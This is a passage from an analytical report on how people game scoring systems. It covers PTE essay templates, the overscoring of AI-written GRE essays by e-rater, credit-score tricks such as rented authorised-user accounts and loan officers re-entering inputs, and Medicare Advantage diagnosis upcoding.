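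Hughes and Clesham report that the 16 essays were 1.04% of the 1,530 on which the raters agreed. The false positive rate, the share of essays without gaming that the software flags as gamed, is higher because the 1,530 include essays that both raters considered gamed. If half of them were gamed, the rate would be about 2.1%. The calculation also leaves out the 470 essays on which the raters disagreed, which are probably the hardest to judge. Pearson decided the 16 disputed cases itself, after the software had classified them. The test is still reasonable evidence that the system rarely penalised an essay without any template text.

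Raters disagree partly because they differ on how much memorised text they will accept. If a candidate opens with a memorised paragraph and then writes a real answer, one rater may forgive it while another won't. Raters also know different templates. Samant and colleagues explain that a rater who sees a template for the first time often gives the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and recognises it only after reading nearly the same words in several more essays. In another sample of 4,000 essays, two readings agreed 77.25% of the time. Given how often each reading labelled essays as templated, they would have agreed about 59% of the time by chance, so agreement beyond chance was only moderate.

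This disagreement limits what software can learn from human labels. Pearson responded in 2024 by giving human raters the software's findings about templates. When raters score the content of the two speaking tasks, they now see whether the system found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the rater and the software disagree about the content score, a senior rater decides.

Pearson tried this marking scheme on 998 people. Speaking scores under the old and new schemes had a correlation of 0.95, so human marking changed little for most candidates. The raters in the trial did not see the notes, so it didn't establish how many more gamed answers people would catch with them. Raters who see a warning may also defer to it, which would make their agreement with the software less informative. Pearson plans to train the software on the raters' decisions, so any mistake the raters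 and software share could become harder to find.

### New templates after each update

Samant and colleagues measured how many templated essays a detector misses. They trained it on 213 essays and tested it on another 106, 55 of which people had labelled as heavily templated. It caught 32 of these, or 58.2%, and wrongly flagged none of the other 51. With so few essays, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. The researchers deliberately set a high threshold, because giving zero to an honest candidate is a serious mistake. As a result, many templated essays get through, including some whose templates weren't on the list.

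The detector compares each essay with the list of known templates and with the question, then measures how much of the remaining text could be the candidate's own. Pearson can add new templates to the list without retraining the model. Microsoft's readable click rules had a similar advantage.

After the first release, the detection rate steadily fell. As with a click filter, the decline could have meant less gaming or better evasion. The researchers inspected recent answers and social media and found that candidates had switched to new templates. Online advisers were telling people that the "algorithm had changed" and that PTE had banned templates. Detections jumped after each later release, then fell again as the advice changed.

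This is unusually direct evidence of participants adapting to a scorer, with the cycle repeating over several months. But Pearson removed the dates and percentages from the published graph, so nobody outside the company can calculate how fast the detection rate fell or how many candidates were involved. Even the number of tests taken would imperfectly measure how many attempts were needed, because candidates share what they learn.

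The advice also changed. Samant and colleagues say that online videos increasingly warned candidates that a template was not enough for full credit, and that they should respond to the question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and avoid errors in what they added. A candidate who can do all this has less need of a template, so the detector may have moved some people from gaming the test to improving their English. However, Pearson's researchers formed this impression from watching the advice and didn't measure anyone's English.

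Pearson (2025) announced the next changes in July, to take effect on 7 August. The new speaking tasks ask candidates to respond to a situation and summarise a group discussion. These tasks may be harder to answer from a script, at least until coaches study them. Hughes and Clesham expected highly motivated candidates to learn to game new tasks eventually.

### When AI writes the essay

Candidates who can use a language model don't need to memorise a template. Zhong and colleagues, most of them at ETS, had ten models write 2,000 essays on two GRE questions, asking for about 500 words each. Experienced GRE raters marked the essays without knowing that software had written them, and e-rater also scored them. The table gives the average scores for six of the models.

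| Model | Human raters | e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 |

E-rater gave essays from all ten AI models a higher average score than human raters did. The gap was widest for Llama 1, which wrote the weakest essays. Human raters gave 78% of its essays a 2 or less, while e-rater gave 78.5% of them a 4 or more. The researchers attribute this to AI-written essays expressing shallow ideas in almost faultless language.

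Nobody had told the models how e-rater worked or asked them to fool it. Hao (2026), one of the researchers, argues in *AI-assisted Writing* that the result doesn't mean e-rater is flawed. Its developers fitted it to human essays, in which good grammar and clear organisation usually accompany good reasoning, and language models weakened that connection. This is a fair account of how the problem arose, but the scores would still mislead a school that relied on them.

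The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024. Newer ones may produce essays with good enough reasoning to earn high marks from people too. That would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't make the score a better measure of the candidate. Hao recommends giving more weight to evidence and reasoning, and screening for AI-written text where the rules forbid it. He considers the problem most serious for unsupervised work, since a test centre can keep the tools out. Hao says detectors could identify the essays in the study with high accuracy, but developers will have to keep updating them as new models appear.

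## Credit scores: studies of loan records

A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, unlike a university, which rarely finds out whether an applicant's essay mark was right. Credit scores can therefore be checked against actual repayment, though this can take years.

### From past repayment to a loan offer

Fair Isaac, an American company, builds the FICO score by comparing two sets of credit reports on the same people, taken two years apart. It looks for the entries in the earlier reports that best predict how people had handled credit by the time of the later ones. Thomas Quinn, a Fair Isaac vice president, described this method at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Financial Services' *What Borrowers Need to Know About Credit Scoring Models and Credit Scores* (2008). He said that payment history contributes about 35% of a FICO score and outstanding debt about 30%.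 The length of a person's credit history contributes 15%, and recent applications for credit and the mix of loan types contribute 10% each. Credit reports don't include income or assets, so a lender has to get those from the applicant.

*Credit Where None is Due?* (Avery, Brevoort and Canner, 2010) describes a model that Federal Reserve staff built to imitate commercial credit scores. They took about 300,000 credit records from June 2003 and checked how each person repaid over the next 18 months. A payment at least 90 days late counted as bad. A selection procedure picked the most useful of 312 possible inputs, such as the age of the oldest account, and assigned points to each range of values. The staff used a separate formula for people with only one or two accounts, whose records are known as thin files. The scores are percentiles, so a quarter of people scored 25 or less.

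A lender uses the score to estimate how much it will lose if it makes a loan, given the chance of default. Suppose 2% of high-scoring borrowers and 8% of low-scoring ones default on a one-year loan of $1,000, and the lender recovers half of what defaulters owe. The expected loss is $10 on a high-scoring borrower and $40 on a low-scoring one, so the low scorer's interest rate has to be about three percentage points higher. The lender refuses applicants who score below some cutoff. It may approve those just above the cutoff for a credit card with a low limit, which caps what it can lose.

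Borrowers can game this system by changing their credit record, and loan officers can do so by changing the figures they enter. A lender that sells its loans can also undermine a score without changing any input, by no longer checking what the score leaves out.

### Renting a place on a stranger's card

An authorised user can use someone else's credit card without being liable for the debt. American credit bureaus add the card's entire history to the user's record, including the years before the user joined. The practice grew out of a 1975 rule that requires lenders to consider accounts a person shares with a spouse. Women had complained that lenders refused them credit because joint accounts appeared only under their husbands' names. But card issuers generally reported all authorised users without indicating which were spouses, so scorers couldn't distinguish spouses from other users.

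Avery and colleagues report that companies began selling places on strangers' credit cards in 2007. The customer paid a fee, and the cardholder received part of it. The card's history was added to the customer's credit record, but the customer never received the card or its number. The companies could thus supply almost immediately a long record of on-time payment, which normally takes many years to build.

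To estimate the effect, the researchers added an imaginary card to each of 232,467 real credit records from 2003. The card was opened in 1987 and had a $15,000 limit and no late payments. It raised scores by an average of 6.9 percentile points. People whose oldest account was less than two years old gained 22.4 points from an average of 37.9, and those with few accounts on record rose from 44.6 to 64.0. More than a quarter of subprime borrowers moved up to the next risk band, near-prime.

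The card did much less for people who had recently missed payments than for people with no credit record. Among subprime borrowers with at least two delinquencies in the past two years, only 7.9% reached near-prime.

These figures are close to the most a customer could expect, because the simulation used a card that was older than 90% of cards and had a higher limit than 90% of them. The simulation also has no repayment data on people who actually rented an account, so it shows how far scores could move but not how much money lenders lost.

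### FICO's change of plan

Fair Isaac acted within months of the renting companies' appearance, without waiting for customers to default. On 5 June 2007, Inman (2007) reported that the next version of the score, FICO 08, would ignore authorised-user accounts. Major lenders had complained about the companies, according to American Banker's *Crackdown on piggybacking creates unintentional woes*.

Dropping an input also removes the legitimate information in it. Over a third of the people in the Federal Reserve sample had an authorised-user account, most of them presumably through family. Avery and colleagues refitted their model without these accounts and tested both versions on new loans. They compared the versions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap at any cutoff score between the share of bad accounts and the share of good accounts that fall below it. Removing the authorised-user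 accounts lowered the statistic from 57.1 percentage points to 57.0. The loss was larger for people with thin or short records, who also had the most to gain from renting access to an account.

The law was a bigger obstacle, since lenders still had to consider spouses' shared accounts. Quinn told the 2008 hearing that Fair Isaac had changed its plan after consulting the Federal Reserve and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. FICO 08 would count authorised-user accounts after all, but would use a new method to limit the effect of rented ones. Fair Isaac (2008) announced the method two days later without explaining how it worked, and estimated that more than 50 million Americans were legitimate authorised users. Under older versions, joining a card with a better payment history could raise a score by as much as 400 points, according to American Banker's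 *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*. The effect was much smaller under FICO 08.

A new version of a credit score protects only the lenders that use it. TransUnion, one of the three national credit bureaus, told American Banker that lenders could take years to switch. During that time, a customer with a rented account could still look good to any lender using an older version.

### Thirteen years to a settlement

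Enforcement was much slower than the redesign. Avery and colleagues noted in March 2010 that the FTC had not yet acted against any renting company. In March 2020 the FTC announced a settlement with BoostMyScore, a Colorado firm that had charged between $325 and $4,000. The FTC alleged that the firm had promised to raise scores by 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks. The firm had also advised cardholders to say they had to run, then hang up at once, if bank staff became suspicious.

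BoostMyScore had taken more than $6.6 million since 2015, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Credit repair company settles FTC charges that it deceived consumers* (2020). The settlement included a judgment for about the same amount, but because the defendants couldn't pay it, the FTC agreed to suspend most of it once they had paid $64,863, about 1% of the total.

A better score can save thousands of dollars on a mortgage, far more than the fees, so customers had reason to pay if the method worked. But the FTC stated in its complaint that most mortgage underwriters disregarded rented accounts. In an earlier FTC case, FICO presented simulations in which adding clean, established accounts rarely raised a low score into the 700s quickly. That fits the Federal Reserve's finding about people with recent delinquencies, though FICO had an interest in showing that its score was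 hard to game.

The FTC based its case largely on the firm's false promises to its customers. The firm's sales therefore show that people would pay to game a score, but they are poor evidence of how many succeeded.

### Loan officers who tried again

A loan officer who enters an applicant's details can often see the decision immediately and change the details. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied this at a large European bank. The bank was probably German, because its scoring system used a score from Schufa, the German credit bureau. Their data covered 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010.

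The bank's software gave each application a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and rejected anything worse than the cutoff. Officers couldn't overrule a rejection, but they could alter the inputs and ask for a new rating. Their bonus, which could reach 25% of their salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid. The official system kept only the last attempt. Most officers didn't know that a separate risk management system stored all 442,255 attempts.

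In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900, and the software returned a rating of 12, too high for the cutoff of 11. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, and on the fourth attempt went back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

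This kind of persistence was common near the cutoff. Before 2009, when the cutoff was 14, applications first rated 14 went through an average of 2.09 attempts, compared with 3.23 for those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank tightened the cutoff to 11 because of the financial crisis, but left the officers' sales targets unchanged. The jump in attempts moved to the new cutoff. Applications first rated 11 averaged 1.93 attempts, compared with 2.76 for those first rated 12. There was no reason for customers' records to become less accurate at exactly the new cutoff, so this shift is strong evidence that officers were responding to the rule. The averages cover the 18 months after the change, so they don't show how soon the officers adapted.

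Officers might still have been correcting honest mistakes. An application that has just failed is more likely than most to contain an error that lowered its rating, so correcting errors would also tend to raise ratings. To test this explanation, Berg and colleagues compared how often borrowers defaulted within a year.

| Loans | Cutoff | Defaults, one or two attempts | Defaults, three or more attempts |
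|---|---|---|---|
| All, before 2009 | 14 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| Final rating of 14, before 2009 | 14 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| All, from 2009 | 11 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
| Final rating of 11, from 2009 | 11 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Borrowers with the same final rating should be about equally risky. At the old cutoff, those who needed at least three attempts defaulted about 70% more often than the rest. Two notches inside the cutoff, where officers had little reason to adjust anything, the difference nearly disappeared. The initial rating also predicted default, but the later changes to it did not, although honest corrections should have improved the prediction.

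Loan officers changed the inputs that were easiest to manipulate. To increase a customer's recorded income, an officer needed a salary certificate, which the bank might check later, but the officer could reduce the customer's recorded debts by leaving one out. Reductions in recorded debts and costs predicted default. Scores based on the customer's existing accounts or on Schufa's records hardly moved between attempts, since officers couldn't edit that data.

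The stored attempts would have given the bank a cheap warning system, but its risk managers had rarely looked at them. However, loans from officers with more practice at scoring defaulted more often, and Berg and colleagues suggest that these officers could reach the rating they wanted in fewer attempts. If so, counting or limiting attempts would catch beginners more easily than experienced officers.

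The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Giving officers more discretion might not have helped. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2013) reports an experiment in which a large bank switched some of its small-business loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. Those officers could use their own judgement, and their loans became 28% more likely to default.

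### When lenders stopped asking

A lender often knows things about a customer that aren't reflected in the credit score. At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Gresham Barrett recalled running a furniture store in a small town. He knew his customers' jobs, families and characters, so he sold on credit to people who looked risky on paper. Economists use the term soft information for this kind of knowledge, which is hard to record and which an outsider can't verify.

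Collecting soft information takes time, and a lender that keeps its loans benefits from the effort through fewer defaults. Securitisation, which means bundling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments, weakens the motive to collect it. The investors base what they pay on the recorded figures, and they bear much of the loss from a bad loan.

Suppose 100 applicants have identical credit records, but 20 of them have jobs at risk. Of those 20, 30% will default, compared with 5% of the others. A lender that asks about jobs turns the 20 away, and 5% of its loans go bad. A model fitted to those loans predicts a 5% default rate for such records. If the lender then starts selling its loans and stops asking about jobs, it accepts all 100 applicants and 10 of them default. The model's prediction is now half the true rate, although every input is accurate. Unlike gaming, the lender's change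 lowers the true quality of accepted borrowers without changing the inputs.

Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig looked for this effect in American mortgages that lenders had securitised without the backing of a government agency. According to Kiefer and Mayock's *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), the three researchers fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, when less of the market was securitised, and used it to predict defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2006. The model consistently predicted too few defaults. Rajan and his colleagues concluded that lenders had come to collect less soft information as securitisation grew, so borrowers with the same recorded figures were now riskier.

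Kiefer and Mayock question whether securitisation is needed to explain such failures. They fitted models to each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and tested them on every other year's. Both a standard regression and a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees, could be very inaccurate outside the year they were fitted to. This was also true of loans made after 2008, when private securitisation had almost vanished. They attribute the errors to changes over time in the link between a borrower's details at the start of the loan and later events, such as a fall in house prices. About 12% of mortgages made in 2007 defaulted within two years, compared with 1.4% of home purchase loans made in 2015.

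These results don't rule out the earlier explanation. Falling house prices probably don't explain why a model underpredicted defaults on loans from as early as 2001, when prices were rising. But Kiefer and Mayock show that a model can fail badly without any change in lenders' incentives, so excess defaults alone can't prove that lenders had stopped checking.

### Altered payslips and invented borrowers

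Apart from the Kenya experiment, there is little public evidence of people gaming lenders that score applicants on their phone use, or coaching one another to do so. Most recent evidence about cheating on loans concerns false documents and identities.

*1 in 5 borrowers use AI to fake mortgage documents* (Information Age, 2026) reports on an online survey of 1,018 Australian borrowers, 18% of whom said they had used AI to create or alter documents for a home loan application, most often bank statements. The headline goes further than the survey, which can't show how common fraud is because it didn't separate people who falsified figures from those who used AI to prepare truthful documents. The share was 56% among respondents under 30 and 36% among those aged 30 to 45. For the average to be only 18%, at least half the sample must have been over 45, and many of them may have taken out their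 mortgages before these tools existed. The survey does suggest that altering documents has become easy.

Professional help may matter more. In August 2026, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, flagged hundreds of millions of dollars in suspected fraudulent home loans across major lenders (Martin, 2026, *AUSTRAC uncovers coordinated mortgage fraud, FBAA calls for industry unity*). The chief executive of ANZ, one of the country's largest banks, told a parliamentary hearing that most of the mortgage fraud found in the bank's review had come through brokers (Tchetchenian, 2026, *Matos claims ‘majority’ of mortgage fraud stems from broker channel*). If brokers bring in most of a bank's loans, they will also bring in most of its fraud even when their customers cheat no more often than others. But a broker who learns what gets past one lender can reuse it for the next client, which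 individual borrowers can't easily do.

One defence is to stop relying on documents the applicant supplies. Martin (2026) reports in *AI-altered loan documents put broker verification under scrutiny* that two Australian broker groups now urge brokers to verify information at its source. Angel Zhong, a finance professor quoted by Information Age, suggested that lenders ask the tax office whether a declared income roughly matches its records, without seeing the full tax return. Even a perfectly forged payslip would then be useless unless the borrower had also declared the false income to the tax office and paid tax on it.

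In other schemes, fraudsters invent the borrower. The IRS's *Federal grand jury indicts Pittsford father and son* (2026) describes an American indictment from August 2026 alleging that two men combined real people's social security numbers with invented details and submitted about 1,072 card applications. They allegedly paid down the balances with fraudulent cheques, which briefly freed up credit until the banks discovered that the cheques were bad. The alleged losses came to about $2.26 million over 12 years, or roughly $2,100 per application.

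### Telling gaming from improvement

A cluster of applicants just above a lender's cutoff doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because borrowers may apply as soon as they pass the cutoff, whether they have really reduced their debts or only cleared a balance for a month.

Later repayment can distinguish between the two explanations for groups of borrowers, but not for individuals. Suppose a group's scores rise enough to reduce its predicted default rate from 8% to 4%. An actual default rate of 4% would mean the improvement was real, 8% would mean the group's risk hadn't changed, and a rate in between would suggest a mixture. A recession would raise defaults in any group, so the fair comparison is with people who borrowed at the same time and whose scores had been at the higher level all along. Hu and colleagues made a similar comparison and found more delinquencies among home buyers who had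 recently moved up a band.

This test can't detect mistaken rejections, because lenders don't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. A higher score brings a lower interest rate, which makes the loan easier to repay. Some borrowers who gamed their scores may therefore repay and look as if they had been good risks from the start.

### Why lenders still use scores

Despite this, credit scores have stayed useful. The Federal Reserve model's Kolmogorov-Smirnov figure of 57 means that some cutoff could, for example, reject 75% of the accounts that went bad and only 18% of the good ones. That figure predates the renting companies, but even at the European bank, where thousands of officers had a motive to cheat, default rates stayed below 4% among loans that had needed three or more attempts.

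Kiefer and Mayock also point out that a score can misjudge the overall level of default and still rank borrowers correctly. If defaults double in every score band, a lender that relies on the old predictions will charge too little, but it will still be right to prefer high scorers. It can correct its prices once the losses appear. Kiefer and Mayock found that fitting a regression to loans from a mix of economic conditions generally made its predictions more stable, but did little to stabilize those of the random forest.

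Many of the inputs are also hard to fake. Someone who wants a record of ten years of punctual payments usually has to make them, and a person who can do that is probably a safer borrower. Most of the known tricks get around this by using someone else's history, as the renting companies did, or by changing figures that nobody verifies.

Repayment data arrive late, however, and help only a lender that has a reason to act on them. Because FICO uses a two-year window, a trick that spreads this year may not show up fully in the data until the year after next. At the 2008 hearing, Barrett argued that lenders would abandon scores that failed to predict default, because a firm whose loans go unpaid won't stay in business for long. That holds for a lender that keeps its loans, but a lender that sells them may have been paid in full before the first borrower misses a payment.

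## Medicare risk scores and poverty scores: studies of public payment data

A lender with a faulty score eventually loses money on bad loans, but a government can overpay because of one for years without going out of business. Correcting the error may also take a new law. However, governments often publish their formulas and let researchers examine the payments. Two well-studied cases are the fees that the United States pays to private health plans and an index that Colombia used to decide who was poor.

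### What one diagnosis is worth

In traditional Medicare, the US government pays doctors and hospitals directly, mostly for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private plan a monthly fee for each member, and the plan covers the care. A flat fee would encourage plans to avoid sick people, so the fee depends on a risk score.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) groups diagnosis codes into categories such as diabetes without complications. It then fits a regression to the records of people in traditional Medicare to estimate how much each condition adds to the next year's costs. The current model relates diagnoses from 2018 to spending in 2019, according to Becker's report *CMS hikes Medicare Advantage rate 2.48% for 2027*. For each plan member, CMS adds up the model's weights for age, sex and the conditions recorded in the previous year. It scales the total so that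 an average person scores 1.0, then multiplies the plan's base payment by this score. CMS therefore pays a plan 20% more for a member who scores 1.2 than for one who scores 1.0.

The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, gives some of the 2022 weights in dollars in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026). A plan received $6,726 a year for the age and sex of an 80-year-old man who wasn't eligible for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Diabetes without complications added $1,284, for a total of $8,010. If the plan also recorded vascular disease, it received another $3,620, which raised the payment by 45% to $11,630.

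Doctors in traditional Medicare have little reason to record every condition, because their fees depend mostly on the procedure. When they leave out a diagnosis, the regression attributes the cost of treating it to the patient's other characteristics, so the weights on those characteristics are too high. A plan that records every condition is then paid at the inflated weights and also paid for the extra diagnosis.

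Recording a real illness that a doctor overlooked is honest and may help the patient. It still counts as gaming in the broad sense used here, because it raises the score without changing what the person would have cost in traditional Medicare, which is what the score should predict.

### How plans find more diagnoses

Plans have two main tools for adding diagnoses. In a health risk assessment, a doctor or nurse asks a member about their health, sometimes during a home visit the plan arranged. In a chart review, the plan's staff search medical records for conditions missing from the doctor's bill. MedPAC counted 9 million conditions that appeared in a chart review in 2022 but in no other record of care that year, and 5.7 million that appeared only in a health risk assessment. Together, these diagnoses brought plans about $34 billion in 2023.

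A condition that nobody treated all year may be mild, out of date or absent. Some plans and their contractors use artificial intelligence to pick the charts most likely to produce revenue. Several lawsuits allege that plans used chart reviews to look for new diagnoses but not to check the ones they had already submitted.

Some plans also pay doctors for each diagnosis or for completing a form that lists suspected conditions, while others give them a share of the plan's revenue. MedPAC cites a study by Meyers and colleagues of doctors who joined corporate primary care practices. The risk scores of these doctors' Medicare Advantage patients had risen by 25% after two years and by 35% after five. The patients did not use correspondingly more care, and a separate risk score based on their prescriptions did not rise.

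### Separating heavier coding from sicker patients

Comparing average risk scores in private plans and traditional Medicare can't show whether the plans record more diagnoses or just attract sicker people. Geruso and Layton (2020), in *Upcoding*, got around this by looking at the average score of everyone on Medicare in a county. If both programmes recorded diagnoses in the same way, people switching between them wouldn't change the county's average, however sick they were. If private plans record more for the same people, the average rises as the plans' share of the county's Medicare population grows.

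Suppose plans add 10% to scores that would otherwise average 1.00. A county with 20% of its people in private plans would average 1.02, and one with 30% would average 1.03. The method assumes that people's health was not also worsening faster in counties where private plans grew faster.

Geruso and Layton found that people in private plans had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than they would have had in traditional Medicare. The range reflects differences between plans, and insurers closely integrated with doctors had the most inflated scores, according to UT Austin's *Upcoding inflates Medicare costs in excess of 2 billion* (2015). According to MedPAC's summary of their results, scores grew about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after a person joined a private plan, and about 2% faster in the second.

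### The size of the overpayment

MedPAC projects that Medicare will pay private plans $615 billion in 2026, which is $76 billion, or 14%, more than the same people would cost in traditional Medicare. It attributes only $22 billion of this to heavier coding and another $57 billion to favourable selection, meaning that people who cost less than their scores predict are more likely to join private plans. Without these two effects, plans would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare. With favourable selection, as with the lender that stopped asking about jobs, the prediction can be wrong even when the recorded inputs are accurate.

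Insurers and their allies dispute these estimates. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the industry-backed Better Medicare Alliance, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the coding difference at just 1.5% to 2%. The comparable MedPAC figure for 2026 is 4% if the analysis accounts for the deduction CMS already makes from plans' scores, and 10% if it doesn't. Critics quoted in Becker's report *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* also complained that MedPAC ignores the programme's value to members. Plans do spend much of the extra money on benefits such as dental care, which is a reason to approve of the spending but doesn't make the scores more accurate.

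One weakness of MedPAC's method is that it assumes people of the same age, sex, Medicaid eligibility and institutional status are equally healthy on average in both programmes, so it attributes any other difference in illness to coding. MedPAC lowered its estimate of the total excess for 2025 from 20% to 17% within a year, mostly because new data showed less coding than it had projected.

Laboratory tests provide a check that doesn't depend on what plans report. MedPAC describes a study by Oseran and colleagues that used test results and medical records, and found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare. Kronick and colleagues used the plans' own submissions and found obesity 96% more often in private plans than in traditional Medicare, and stage 3 kidney disease 56% more often. These differences are hard to explain without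 heavier coding. Diabetes was more common in private plans, so some of the extra diagnoses reflect extra illness. Kronick and colleagues put the overall gap in 2021 at 17.4%, and a separate study by Jacobs and Layton put it at 18.6%, both slightly above MedPAC's estimates.

### The same deduction for every plan

CMS began deducting 3.41% from all plans' scores in 2010. Congress set a minimum deduction of about 4.9% for 2014. The minimum rose to 5.9% by 2018 and has stayed there. CMS may deduct more than the minimum but never has. By MedPAC's estimates, coding raised plans' scores by about 12% in 2020 and 17% in 2023. The overpayment left after the deduction grew from about $4 billion in 2017 to $38 billion in 2023.

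Theory suggests that subtracting a constant works well if all plans game their scores to the same degree, but they don't. Among the ten largest insurers in 2024, average scores ranged from about 8% below those in traditional Medicare to about 20% above. After a deduction of 5.9%, a plan that inflates its scores by 20% still has scores 13% too high, while a plan that codes like traditional Medicare has scores 5.9% too low. About half of the insurers, with 16% of members, coded less heavily than the deduction assumes, so they lost money. Raising the deduction to 9.3%, which MedPAC calculates would cancel the average effect in 2026, would penalise those insurers further.

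Competition makes this worse because even an insurer that dislikes the practice has a reason to copy it. In an example from MedPAC, two plans cover the same people at the same cost, but one has an average risk score of 0.97 and the other has raised its score to 1.03 by recording more diagnoses. The first can offer members $15 a month in extra benefits, and the second can offer $52. A third plan with a score of 0.97 and the top quality rating can offer $49, so a plan gains slightly more from recording more diagnoses than from earning the top rating.

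### Audits that reached few plans

CMS also audits medical records and recovers money for diagnoses that the records don't support. Audits address only part of the problem, because a well-documented diagnosis passes even if a doctor in traditional Medicare wouldn't have recorded it.

The early audits found many errors but recovered little money. Most of the contracts that CMS audited for 2007 had overpayment rates well over 10%. CMS recovered only $13.7 million from 37 contracts, because it sought repayment just for the 201 members it sampled from each. It did no audits for 2008 to 2010. Of 90 audits covering 2011 to 2013, 71 found that the plan had been overpaid.

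CMS would recover much more if it applied the error rate in the sample to the rest of the contract, a method called extrapolation. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members eligible for audit, and the average overpayment in a representative sample of 201 is $1,000. CMS would recover $201,000 from the sample alone, but $50 million with extrapolation. It adopted extrapolation in a February 2023 rule, for payments from 2018 on. Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued, and in September 2025 a federal court struck down the rule because CMS had not followed the proper procedure for making it. CMS has filed notice of an appeal, and has expanded the audits from 58 contracts for 2018 to 355 for 2019.

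Choosing audit targets well might also help. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* ranks contracts by how often people who switch from traditional Medicare receive diagnoses, compared with people who switch to other plans in the same area. Patients in highly ranked contracts received fewer of the treatments and prescriptions that normally accompany those diagnoses, which suggests that some of the illnesses were exaggerated. In a simulation, audits guided by even an imperfect ranking recovered overpayments faster than random audits, as long as diagnoses were fairly rare and their frequency varied widely between contracts.

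### Dropping the easily inflated diagnoses

UT Austin reported in 2015 that Geruso proposed giving less weight to the conditions that are easiest to manipulate, as a strategy-robust rule would. CMS had already started to do something similar, phasing in a model between 2014 and 2016 that left out some of the diagnoses that plans recorded unusually often. MedPAC estimates that this reduced the coding gap by about 2.5 percentage points, but it also found that coding grew faster during the phase-in. Plans presumably shifted their efforts to the conditions that still raised their payments.

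A larger revision, known as V28, began in 2024 and took full effect in 2026. CMS removed angina, for example, which the heaviest-coding fifth of contracts had recorded 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare. It also gave the same weight to diabetes with and without complications, because plans had recorded complications far more often. The equal weights reduce the incentive to exaggerate complications while keeping diabetes in the score.

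In 2024, the coding gap would have been about 18% under the old model and 9% under the new one. MedPAC's breakdown shows that the revision generally took the most from the insurers that coded most heavily.

| Insurer's coding gap under the old model | Average reduction under V28, in percentage points | Share of members |
|---|---|---|
| Over 25% | 23.3 | 1.5% |
| 20% to 25% | 11.5 | 20.0% |
| 15% to 20% | 8.5 | 30.8% |
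| 10% to 15% | 5.5 | 19.3% |
| 5% to 10% | 5.0 | 4.2% |
| 0% to 5% | 7.9 | 9.1% |
| −10% to 0% | 1.6 | 4.8% |

Dropping inputs was therefore much better targeted than the uniform deduction, though still uneven. Three insurers with gaps of 14.5% to 14.9% under the old model had gaps of 0.5%, 8.6% and 11.8% under the new one.

These results may make V28 look better than it is. Payments for 2024 depended on diagnoses from 2023, before CMS had paid anyone under the new model, so insurers had little time to adapt. MedPAC's projection of a 10% gap in 2026 also makes no explicit allowance for adaptation. *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026) identifies insurers' response to the model as a subject that still needs study. Members haven't lost out on average. Plans lowered their bids, the prices they offer for providing standard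 Medicare benefits, and the money available for extra benefits reached a record in 2026.

### The rules for 2027

CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026), issued on 6 April, keeps the V28 model and the 5.9% deduction. The main change is that CMS will no longer count diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, except for members who have switched to a different insurer. Plans submit these reviews without tying the diagnosis to the record of a particular visit. CMS will also exclude diagnoses from audio-only appointments.

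The new rules will probably save much less than the $24 billion that chart reviews brought plans in 2023. That figure includes reviews linked to a visit and predates V28, and plans can keep some of the money by linking the diagnosis to a visit. The new rules also still count diagnoses found only in health risk assessments, although MedPAC recommended in 2016 that CMS stop counting them.

CMS proposed refitting the model on 2023 diagnoses and 2024 spending, but dropped the idea after receiving a record of nearly 47,000 comments on its proposals. The insurers' trade body AHIP (2026) had supported newer data and limits on unlinked reviews, but objected that the combined changes would cut funding too much. The average payment increase for 2027 went from a proposed 0.09% to 2.48%, partly because CMS kept the old model and partly because it had newer cost data.

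Refitting the model would not have corrected for inflated diagnoses the way retraining does in theory. CMS fits the weights to people in traditional Medicare, whose doctors mostly have no reason to inflate diagnoses, so if Medicare Advantage plans start recording a condition in many healthy people, its weight stays the same. Fitting the model to the plans' own members would lower the weight, because the average cost of people with the diagnosis would fall.

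### A poverty score with a known cutoff

Colombia began interviewing households for its Census of the Poor in 1994. Answers to about two dozen questions on housing, utilities, education and family circumstances produced a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. In towns and cities, people who scored 47 or less could receive subsidised health insurance and, later, other benefits. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the software that calculated the score, but each municipality ran its own interviews and processed the answers.

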